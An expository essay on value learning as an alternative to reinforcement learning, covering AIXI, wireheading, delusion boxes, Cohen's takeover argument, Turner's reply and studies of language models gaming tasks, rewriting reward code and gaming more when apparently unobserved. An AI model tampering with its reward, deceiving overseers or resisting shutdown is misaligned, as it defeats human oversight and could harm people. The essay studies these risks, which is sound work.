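# Learning an Initially Unknown Utility Function: Can Value Learning Keep the Main Benefit of Reinforcement Learning?

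## Rewards, utility functions and the question Dewey asked

Value learning is a proposal for building an artificial agent without fully stating its goal beforehand. The agent starts out uncertain about which goal is right, treats what it observes as evidence, and acts on its current estimate. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed this as an alternative to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical signal of success. Reinforcement learning was attractive because designers could reward an agent for doing well without first defining what "well" meant. Dewey argued that reward still gives the agent a goal, and that this goal is the wrong one. He asked whether designers could keep the convenience of reinforcement learning by other means.

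### Actions, observations and rewards

The vocabulary of the debate comes largely from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an input. The interaction history is the sequence of actions and inputs up to a given time. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given that history.

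Reinforcement learning adds a reward to this. Hutter splits every input into an ordinary observation and a reward, which is a single number, and defines the agent's task as maximizing the sum of its future rewards. The agent therefore observes its reward through the same channel as a camera image or a temperature reading. His stated reason is that people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

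Hutter's example is a long series of chess games in which each cycle is one move. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of a game if it has won without illegal moves, and 0 otherwise. Since nearly every move earns nothing, an agent that looked only at the next reward would play very badly. Maximizing the sum of its rewards makes the agent try to win as many games as it can, as fast as it can. The designer specifies what counts as winning, and the agent has to find out how to win.

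In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto likewise advise that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, reasoning that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. This assumes a limit on what the agent can affect, and the assumption is safer for a chess program than for a machine that can find and alter the equipment that issues its rewards.

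### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is more general. It gives a score to each outcome, or to each whole interaction history, with higher scores for better ones. Total reward is one such function, which adds up the rewards in the history. Other utility functions don't depend on the rewards. One might score a history by how many parcels arrived undamaged, according to the observations.

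An agent cannot be sure which history its actions will lead to, so the standard way to rank its options is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible history's utility multiplied by its probability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which the utility is a sum of rewards. In every round the agent picks option 1 or option 2 and collects that many points, but option 2 has a one-half chance of permanently ending the interaction before the points arrive. Points in round $t$ are multiplied by $2^{-t}$, which keeps the infinite sum finite. Always picking option 1 yields $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots=1$. Always picking option 2 has a lower expected utility, $2\left(\frac14+\frac1{16}+\frac1{64}+\dots\right)=\frac23$, even though it offers twice as many points per round.

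It is not obvious that a person's goals should fit into a single number. The usual argument that they do is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply to interaction histories. Take someone who compares lotteries over histories, and suppose that four conditions hold:

- The person has a verdict on every pair of lotteries, even if the verdict is indifference (completeness).
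- The verdicts never run in a circle (transitivity).
- Mixing both lotteries with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, does not change the verdict (independence).
- For any three lotteries ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).

Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries just as the person does, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

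Bowling and colleagues asked how far reward can stand in for utility. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. In one sense this follows from the four conditions, because the reward for each step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history, and these rewards add up to the utility. But such a reward can depend on the whole history, so in general nobody can compute it from the latest observation alone. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, which governs how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step comes before both.

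Reward can therefore express many goals, though not all. Sutton and Barto, asking whether it is an adequate notion of a goal, answered "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". However, the construction derives reward from a goal. It starts with a person who can already compare every pair of lotteries, and who has therefore specified most of the goal before any reward is defined.

### Beliefs about an unknown environment

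Calculating expected utility also requires probabilities. In an unfamiliar environment, a Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis about the environment and revises it into a posterior probability as observations come in.

Suppose that a slot machine is either generous, and pays one point on 90 percent of pulls, or stingy, and pays one point on 10 percent. The agent's prior probability for "generous" is 0.25. It pulls once and the machine pays. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

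$$P(\text{generous}\mid\text{payout})=\frac{0.25\times0.9}{0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1}=\frac{0.225}{0.300}=0.75$$

A single payout has tripled the probability of "generous" and raised the expected value of the next pull from 0.3 points to 0.7.

Now suppose the agent can also choose a second machine that pays half a point every time. With one round to play, it should take the sure half point. With five rounds, it does better to try the unknown machine once, then stay if it pays and switch to the sure machine if it does not. The trial is worth 0.3 points on average, and each of the four later rounds is worth $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.5=0.56$, for an expected total of 2.54 points against 2.5 from the sure machine. Exploring raises the expected total, so the agent explores without anyone having programmed curiosity into it.

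AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter first defined in 2000, does the same on the largest possible scale. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its inputs. Each program $q$ has the prior weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so that a program one bit longer than another counts half as much. The history then rules out every program that would have produced different inputs. To choose its action in cycle $k$, AIXI considers every possible continuation of the history up to a final cycle $m$ and picks the action with the highest expected total reward:

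$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(x_k\dots x_m\mid \text{history},\,a_k\dots a_m)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $x$ an input, $r$ the reward inside each input, and $\xi$ the probability that the surviving programs jointly assign to a sequence of inputs. Each "max" is a choice by the agent, and each sum is an average over what the environment may do next. No computer can carry out this calculation. Even Hutter's reduced version, which is limited to programs of length up to $l$ running for time $t$ each, needs computing time on the order of $t\cdot2^l$. Theorists can use AIXI as a definition of ideal reinforcement learning and test arguments against it.

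Hutter called AIXI parameter-free and expected it to be universally optimal, but both descriptions need qualifying. His own article describes two possible environments in which the agent's first action irrevocably decides whether all later rewards are 1 or 0, and the action that leads to 1s in one environment leads to 0s in the other. No agent can do well in both without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The choice of prior matters too. Even a prior over all programs contains an assumption about the world, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of universal priors under which AIXI misbehaves drastically. It also shows that a change of prior can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard measure of machine intelligence, although AIXI has the highest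 score on that measure by construction.

### Two unknowns

Hutter wrote that AI systems ought to be useful to humans, but that outside a few special cases, people don't know beforehand what the environment or the utility function is. He built AIXI to address this difficulty. Chess is a special case because its rules already define what it is to play well, so unlimited computing power would make it trivial. The same power would not make driving a car trivial, Hutter explains, because even defining that problem properly is a challenge.

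AIXI handles these two unknowns differently. It learns about the environment by using Bayes's rule to update a prior over hypotheses, but it has no hypotheses or prior about the utility function. Instead, its designers have to rely on whoever controls the reward channel to send high rewards when the agent is being useful. AIXI can be uncertain about which rewards an action will bring, but never about whether it should maximize reward.

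Hutter, working with Wyeth, has since extended the theory of AIXI to agents with a much wider class of utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter recall that the choice of reward as AIXI's target "was motivated by the promise of reinforcement learning", and they suggest that people may want a utility function that the user can specify to make AI systems safe. This allows a wider choice of goals, but the user must again state the goal.

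### Dewey's question

Dewey's six-page paper appeared at AGI-11, a conference on human-level and more-than-human artificial intelligence that Google hosted in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. It builds on an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Dewey concluded that how well human values fared after such an event would depend on the goals of the resulting agents. An engineer who notices a badly chosen reward in a warehouse robot can change it, but there may be no one able to do so after an intelligence explosion.

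Dewey quoted Hutter's statement of the problem and accepted it. Designers do not know the utility function in advance, and reinforcement learning "seemed to allow us" to use an agent anyway, without first defining its goal clearly. An agent with an explicit utility function seems to lack this benefit, because somebody has to supply the function. Dewey asked whether such agents could nevertheless offer it. The proposed answer was the value learner, which treats the utility function much as AIXI treats the environment, as an unknown to weigh and learn about. According to Dewey, such an agent can learn whatever utility function its designers have in mind, even if it knows nothing about that function at the start, provided that they tell it what counts as evidence. This is a large requirement, because a utility function only scores histories and makes no predictions that observations could test.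 A hypothesis about a slot machine, by contrast, specifies how often the machine will pay, so an observed payout is directly relevant to it.

How much a value learner would have to achieve depends on what the main benefit of reinforcement learning is. One undisputed part is that a reinforcement learner works out for itself how to reach its goal, as does any other agent that maximizes expected utility. A designer may also hope to avoid writing down the goal, which is different from hoping to avoid having to know it at all.

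Reinforcement learning can help when a goal is hard to write down. A driving examiner can tell good driving from bad without being able to write rules for the difference that hold on every street. If the examiner gives the rewards, no one has to write those rules, though the examiner must still recognize good driving. Much everyday practice doesn't rely on this kind of judgment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the method relies on the user to define the reward function. A user who defines it with a formula still has to write down the goal.

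Not knowing the goal is a harder problem. *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading-group post on value learning, compares the learner to a person who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. Her needs define the helper's goal indirectly, and the helper acts on a best guess while learning more. This works because the friend knows what she needs, or at least because facts about her would settle it. But no one knows what people should want from machines far more capable than themselves, so nobody can give rewards reliably, and it is unclear what a learner should take as evidence.

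Hutter's complaint was about knowledge, while Dewey mainly hoped to recover the convenience of not having to define a utility function. An agent that learned its utility function from the examiner's verdicts would provide that convenience, but Hutter's complaint would still apply to the drives that the examiner is unsure how to judge.

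## The goal that reinforcement learning fixes

Suppose the driving examiner has a dial that sends the car's computer a number between 0 and 1. The car's designers then don't have to decide beforehand how many minutes of delay are as bad as frightening one cyclist. They only need a reward proportional to their satisfaction, which the examiner can provide by turning the dial. The examiner can also respond on the spot to events nobody foresaw, whereas a written utility function would have had to cover them in advance.

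Dewey accepted that reinforcement learning spares designers this work but denied that it leaves the agent's goal open. An agent that maximizes reward already has the goal of receiving high numbers. The examiner's idea of good driving matters to the agent only because it affects those numbers.

### Dewey's argument

Dewey worked with a simplified form of the AIXI formula. It replaces the alternating choices and averages with a single sum over all the ways in which the interaction could continue until the final cycle $m$:

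$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{\text{continuations}}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;P(\text{continuation}\mid\text{history},\,a_k)$$

As before, the agent takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Experience improves the probabilities $P$ but never changes the term $(r_k+\dots+r_m)$, which the designers fixed when they chose the formula.

Because that term contains only rewards, two histories with the same rewards have the same value to the agent, whatever else happens in them. In one history, the car drives a family home safely and the examiner sends ten 1s. In another, the car's computer has gained control of the dial and sends itself ten 1s while the family waits at the curb. Both histories score 10. If the computer sends itself an eleventh 1, the history with the stranded family scores higher.

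Human goals can therefore be, at best, a means to reward. A car may drive carefully for years because this is the most reliable way it has found to earn reward. Further rewards and penalties will change the agent's predictions about what brings reward, and therefore its behavior, but they will never make the formula rank histories by how well the car drove.

The designers must then keep reward tied to their goals for as long as the agent runs. This means protecting the equipment that sets and carries the reward, as well as the people who judge the agent. Hutter had already noted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. The general problem is usually called wireheading, where an agent gains reward by altering the signal without achieving what the signal was supposed to measure. Even an agent that plays chess for reward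 could do this if it found a way to reach the equipment that records its wins.

A weak agent may have no better way to get reward than to do what its designers want. A more capable agent can consider more plans and predict their results more accurately, so it is more likely to find one that earns reward without serving human goals. A weak agent's good behavior is therefore poor evidence that a more capable agent will behave well. After an intelligence explosion, the agent might be far better at finding such plans than anyone is at blocking them.

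*Delusion Box*, a short reference article, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had previously raised a worry like Dewey's, arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Such behavior requires an agent that actually chooses its actions by their expected reward, and some way of getting more reward than doing the intended task would bring. It doesn't require a programming error or an agent that misunderstands its instructions.

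### Whether reward can express the right goal

One might answer that the designers should choose better rewards. If Sutton's reward hypothesis is right, they can express any goal as maximizing some reward. Bowling and colleagues' result supports the hypothesis, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history.

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues considered three ways a person might state a task: saying which policies are acceptable, ranking policies, or ranking the paths an agent could take. For each, they found tasks that no reward can express if it depends only on the agent's current situation and action.

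A small example shows the difficulty. A delivery robot passes two junctions, and either turn at junction 1 leads to the same junction 2. Its owner wants it to turn the same way both times, and doesn't mind which way. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at junction 1, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ those at junction 2. Whatever numbers the owner picks,

$$(L_1+R_2)+(R_1+L_2)=(L_1+L_2)+(R_1+R_2)$$

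The two mixed routes together earn as much as the two acceptable routes together. If both acceptable routes earn the highest possible total, both mixed routes must earn it too, so the robot has no reason to avoid them. The owner can fix this by letting the reward at junction 2 depend on the history, that is, on which way the robot turned at junction 1.

These limits are fairly easy to accept. More important for Dewey's question, someone must specify the goal first here too. Abel and colleagues gave an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists, but it takes the task as an input. A reward function that captures good driving may exist without anyone having written it down.

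A reward function also differs from a reward signal. In these theorems, a reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens. Dewey's agent maximizes the signal, which is the number it receives, so even a perfect rule doesn't help if the agent can replace the number before it arrives.

### Agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an agent with exactly this power. They divided its environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", a device that converts the inner environment's output into what the agent observes. The agent writes the program for the box. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it display whatever it likes. Ring and Orseau then worked out what four idealized agents, all modeled on AIXI, would do:

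- A reinforcement learner makes the box display the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 when its observations meet a set condition, makes the box display observations that meet the condition.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by predicting its next observation, makes the box display something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the environment as it can, does not use the box consistently, because its own program can teach it nothing about the inner environment.

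The reinforcement learner doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, on the generous assumption that honest work earns the maximum if there is no box. The agent therefore tampers, at the latest, once

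$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is two thirds if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. Higher rewards for honest work may delay tampering, but a capable agent that has explored its surroundings can become more than 91 percent sure that it can alter its own inputs.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel, so its behavior suggests that replacing reward with a utility function is not enough to solve the problem. Ring and Orseau's agent halves the value of success with each cycle of delay. If actually reaching the goal takes ten cycles, and three faked observations would satisfy the condition, the box becomes the better choice once its probability exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. But the agent's utility function depends only on its observations. A function of the whole interaction history can also take into account the actions that produced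 them.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box display a reward of 0. The reinforcement learner can then collect the maximum reward only while its program is intact, so the best policy for gaining reward is also the best policy for survival. To wirehead, it needs to falsify only its reward and can leave its other observations unaltered, so it can still see someone coming to switch it off. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, by contrast, have to falsify the observations themselves.

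Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" and support them with "arguments" instead of presenting theorems and proofs. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to discover the box, and they derive the equivalence with a survival agent only for an ideal agent that knows its environment. They establish what behavior follows from the reward-maximizing formula, but not how a real agent would discover that it can alter its reward.

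### A perfect measure and a camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne took up that question in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explained the argument in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always a correct measure of how good the world is. This removes the difficulty of defining success. Someone still has to get the number into the computer, so a camera films the display and a program reads the digits.

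The agent now has two explanations of its past rewards. Its reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera records. Both explanations fit all the evidence so far, because the two numbers have always matched. The agent can test which is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, its reward is the number on the paper. It concludes that the camera's input determines its reward, and from then on it tries to control that input.

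Cohen gives six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias toward the explanation its designers intended.
4. Tests of the competing explanations cost it little.
5. Its range of possible actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control, which in Cohen's account means taking over the world.
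6. It can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about learning lead the agent to tamper with the camera, and those about power explain why it would do more than use a sheet of paper. People would object to a small act of tampering and shut the agent down, so it would be a poor way to secure reward over the long run. Even with people out of the way, comets could still threaten its reward. Cohen's agent would work to raise the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, since its goal includes no stopping point and more energy can always provide a little more protection for its sensors. According to University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

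Extra training may not remove the ambiguity. An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this would require a signal, perhaps a button. The agent could then suppose that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Each such measure makes the unwanted explanation a little more complicated, and Cohen leaves open whether designers could complicate it enough that the agent would ignore it.

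The assumptions also limit the argument's scope. For a chess program, the hypothesis that it receives reward for winning is far simpler than one that includes the planet Earth and a computer running the game, so a rational program would not test the second. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may not find tests worthwhile. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. The argument covers capable, far-sighted agents that act in the open world and keep working out where their reward comes from. This class is much smaller than reinforcement learning as a whole, but it includes the agents that worried Dewey.

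For those agents, the magic box strengthens Dewey's argument, in which designers turn to reward because they cannot state their goal. Cohen's designers have a flawless measure of their goal and still meet the same problem, so a better driving examiner would not solve it.

### Turner's reply

All these arguments concern an agent that chooses its actions by the reward it expects. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) denies that reinforcement learning, as people practice it, tends to produce such an agent. Turner discusses policy-gradient training, a common family of methods in which a neural network produces actions and a separate program computes a reward for them. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. The network doesn't have to predict the reward, or even observe it. Turner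 suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid its associations with pleasure.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as those for recognizing trash and picking it up. Eventually the robot can predict that it could press the button itself. But doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would then put away less trash. If its decisions depend on how much trash it will put away, that is a reason not to press the button. Turner thinks that people who don't want to become drug addicts are in a similar position.

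Training keeps the networks that earn the most reward. Turner argues that this favors seeking anything that goes along with reward just as strongly as seeking reward itself. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain place, and the only red object is there. Training will then equally favor an agent that seeks reward, one that seeks that place and one that seeks red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people whose main aim is to maximize it. Under certain conditions, some learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximizes reward, but Turner points out that these conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

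To tell the cases apart, the essay also defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Earning a lot of reward does not by itself make a system a reward optimizer.

Turner's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. It covers policy-gradient methods in which the system does not plan with an explicit model of the world, and he allowed that other algorithms might behave differently. He also says that starting from a pretrained language model affects the argument in ways he does not analyze. Training now usually starts from such a model, which has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders. If it sometimes reasons about how to please the grader, further training can strengthen that reasoning. Even a robot that cares only about trash might seize the button. Quintin Pope, whom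 Turner quotes, remarks that an AI might want to control it to stop people from changing its values.

### Reward as an aim and reward as a training signal

Dewey and Turner describe different roles for reward. AIXI uses reward to choose its actions, whereas policy-gradient training uses it to update the network. Turner accepts that AIXI is "explicitly a reward-maximizer" and would wirehead, and denies only that real training leads toward anything like AIXI.

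The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no equally clear model of an agent. "The agent" can mean the trained network alone, or the network together with the algorithm that trains it. The combination may well count as maximizing reward even if the network alone does not.

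*Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes a success metric, which guides learning, from the target states that a system learns to bring about. Once training stops, the deployed system still pursues its target states but no longer learns from the metric. A system that keeps learning, as people do, does both at the same time.

Much of the disagreement between Turner and Cohen is about whether the agent is still learning its goal while it works. Cohen answers Turner by imagining an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game it has to find out what earns points, so it must treat the score it sees as evidence about what to do. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. Turner's robot has already learned one job and retains what it learned. Cohen's point is persuasive for systems that people expect to learn new goals from feedback while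 they work, but much less so for a system that has finished training.

Cohen also asks how a system could become far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to. As the case of the red object suggests, a system can earn a great deal of reward by pursuing something that always accompanied reward in training, rather than reward itself. The difference would show only when one occurred without the other.

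Designers who build reward into an agent's decisions still have some choice in how they do it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with its reward. One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function may later change. Judged that way, installing a more generous function gains the agent nothing. The agent could still feed false information to its current function, and preventing that needs a separate remedy. Both remedies change what the agent maximizes, so they confirm Dewey's diagnosis of the unmodified design.

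Dewey's argument therefore holds for agents that choose their actions by the reward signal they expect to receive, provided that they can affect the signal, but not for every system trained with rewards. A weaker version applies to trained systems. Training strengthens whatever produced reward, and the resulting goal may be neither reward nor what the designers wanted. In one respect this is worse than Dewey's case, where the designers at least know what goal their agent has.

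### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks graded by a program or another model. The grade sometimes comes from a reward model, a function fitted to human judgments. The term "reward hacking" covers both exploiting a flaw in the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job, and trying to tamper with the mechanism that issues the reward. Exploiting a flawed task is compatible with both views, since training also reinforces shortcuts that score well. Tampering with the reward mechanism is closer to what Dewey predicted.

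Models do exploit flawed tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score highly through actions the designers did not intend. Every model they tested did this at non-negligible rates in most of the settings. The rates were highest for xAI's Grok 4 and lowest for Anthropic's Claude models. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate substantially, which suggests that the training contributes to the behavior.

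Direct tampering with reward seems much rarer. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in fewer than one in 500 trials.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025. The results of two independent studies of reward hacking were consistent and included a progression from simple gaming to direct tampering that persisted despite standard countermeasures. Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the risk but has significant flaws. They noted that the base rates were low and that nobody had confirmed that the behavior emerges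 under natural conditions.

The low rates support Turner against the view that every trained system will take control of its reward as soon as it can. They are weaker evidence against Dewey and Cohen, whose arguments concern agents capable enough to do this without being stopped. On Cohen's account, an agent that expects people to notice and shut it down has good reason to do the task, whatever its goal.

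Behavior alone cannot show what a model is aiming for, so some researchers vary what the model believes. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming of tasks depended on whether it believed that anyone was overseeing it, that the grader was capable, and that partial success would earn points. A blind habit would not depend on these beliefs, and the post concludes that the gaming is more than a crude heuristic. The result suggests that language models are somewhat closer to the agent Cohen describes, which reasons about where its reward comes from. But it does not show that they value the score for its own sake, because a model that only aimed to get its work accepted would respond to the same facts about the grader.

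## From one fixed utility function to a pool of candidates

Dewey's alternative to reinforcement learning starts by changing one term in the agent's formula. A reward maximizer adds up the rewards in each possible future. The new agent instead applies a utility function $U$ to the whole interaction history:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}U(h)\;P(h\mid\text{history},\,a_k)$$

Here $h$ is any complete history, up to the final cycle, that could extend the present one. Dewey called an agent that works this way an observation-utility maximizer. Its designers write $U$ beforehand, and later experience improves only the predictions $P$.

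In the example of the car and the stranded family, let $U$ be 1 for any history in which the car brings the family home safely, and 0 for any other. $U$ is then 0 for the history in which the car's computer takes over the dial and sends itself eleven 1s. That history still contains the 1s, because the computer observed them, but they don't affect $U$, so the computer gains nothing by taking over the dial.

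### Why the agent leaves its utility function alone

An agent that can rewrite its own program could replace $U$ with a function that gives every history the top score. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would do this. They describe a chess program that sends its moves as text and finds a bug in the interface that lets one particular command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

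Whether the program sends the command depends on how it evaluates its plans. Suppose that it now wins 60 percent of its games and would win 10 percent after the change, because it would no longer have any reason to pick good moves. Everitt and colleagues consider three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have by then. Sending the command is worth 1 per game and leaving itself alone is worth 0.6, so it sends the command.
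- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts its later moves as if the command would not affect them. Both options come out at 0.6, so it may send the command by accident.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present function and foresees the effect on its moves. Sending the command is worth 0.1 and leaving itself alone is worth 0.6, so it leaves itself alone.

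They prove that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal changes itself only into versions that also act optimally by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, and the result holds even though the model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly raises the value it expects. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

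Dewey's formula applies the same $U$ to every future, so an observation-utility maximizer is not hedonistic, but it could still be ignorant. AIXI, for example, chooses its actions as though it were outside its environment, and agents designed that way typically fail to foresee what a change to their own program would do. An observation-utility maximizer that can affect its own hardware therefore needs predictions that cover the hardware too.

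### Judging the world behind the sensors

The chess program could also cheat without changing its utility function. If it altered the software that reports the position, it could make that software report a win. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out. The later study of reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues uses the example of an agent that pushes stones around a small grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Even if nobody alters that rule, a sensor that registered rocks as diamonds would raise the calculated reward.

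A function of the whole history offers some protection against this, since it can give a low score to any history in which the agent tampered with its camera, however good the pictures looked afterward. The self-modification paper counts this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. But such a $U$ is hard to write, because it would have to identify every form of tampering from a long record of commands and pixels. The actions in a history are motor commands, and the same command to a robot arm may turn a steering wheel in one situation and cover a lens in another.

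Hibbard's model-based utility functions make this easier. The agent first learns a model of its environment from the interaction history. It then uses the model to estimate what state the world is in, and the utility function scores the state. If $u(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the score of a history is

$$U(h)=\sum_s u(s)\,P(s\mid h)$$

Let $u$ be 1 if the family is at home and 0 if it is not. In one history, the car drives the family home and its camera shows the front door. The model gives a probability of, say, 0.98 that the family is home. In another history, the car leaves the family at the curb and holds a photograph of the front door up to the camera. The images are the same, but the second history also includes the action of holding up the photograph, so the model gives a probability of perhaps 0.02, without needing a rule about photographs. The agent also has a reason to keep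 its camera clean, because it can bring about the states it values more reliably if it knows which state it is in.

All this depends on the model. If the model treats the camera as infallible, the photograph fools the agent. Everitt and colleagues add that Hibbard showed how such functions solve the delusion-box problem only in specific cases.

A further difficulty is that $u$ must refer to something in the model, and the agent builds the model itself. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) contrasts Google's self-driving car of the time with an imagined corporate server. Engineers largely designed the car's model, with its curbs, signs and cyclists, so they knew what each part stood for. The server talks to all the corporation's customers and learns a model of how billions of people influence one another. No human mind could take in that model, so no designer could build in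 safeguards as detailed as the car's.

Designers who wanted the server to care about its customers' friendships would first have to find something in the model that represents friendships. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay about this difficulty, calls it "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". People's values concern things they infer rather than directly observe, such as whether a friend is happy. A learned model may contain no variable that corresponds to such a thing, or several that come close.

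### AIXI without rewards

Hibbard defined utility over the world instead of over observations. Wyeth and Hutter still defined it over histories, and found that AIXI without rewards can maximize any continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events late enough in a history can change its value only by an arbitrarily small amount.

Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that receives a one-time reward of $1-1/t$ for first taking a certain action in round $t$, so it gets 0 in round 1, 1/2 in round 2 and 2/3 in round 3. Waiting one more round always increases the reward, but waiting forever yields nothing, so an expected-utility maximizer has no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy always exists when the utility function is continuous.

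They also had to decide how much utility to assign to a history that breaks off, because some programs in AIXI's prior predict only a finite stretch of history. If utility is a sum of rewards, the usual formula stops adding at the break. A general utility function needs an explicit score for the unfinished history, and Wyeth and Hutter discuss two ways to choose one. The designers can treat the break as the agent's death and score what came before it, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next and score the history by its worst possible continuation.

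This choice can reverse a decision. In their example of the agent that picks option 1 or option 2, always picking option 2 was worth $\frac23$, less than the 1 from option 1, because the interaction might end at any time. The smallest reward in that example is one point. If the agent fills the missing rounds with that worst case, option 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\left[2\cdot2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\right]=1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$$

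and beats option 1. The points and the probabilities of a break are the same in both calculations. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the breaks represent death, and they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Someone who writes a utility function has to settle the matter anyway.

### The price of a fixed goal

An observation-utility maximizer lacks the convenience that made reinforcement learning attractive, because its designers must write all of $U$ before it starts. The car's designers, for example, can no longer leave any of $U$ for the examiner to convey with the dial.

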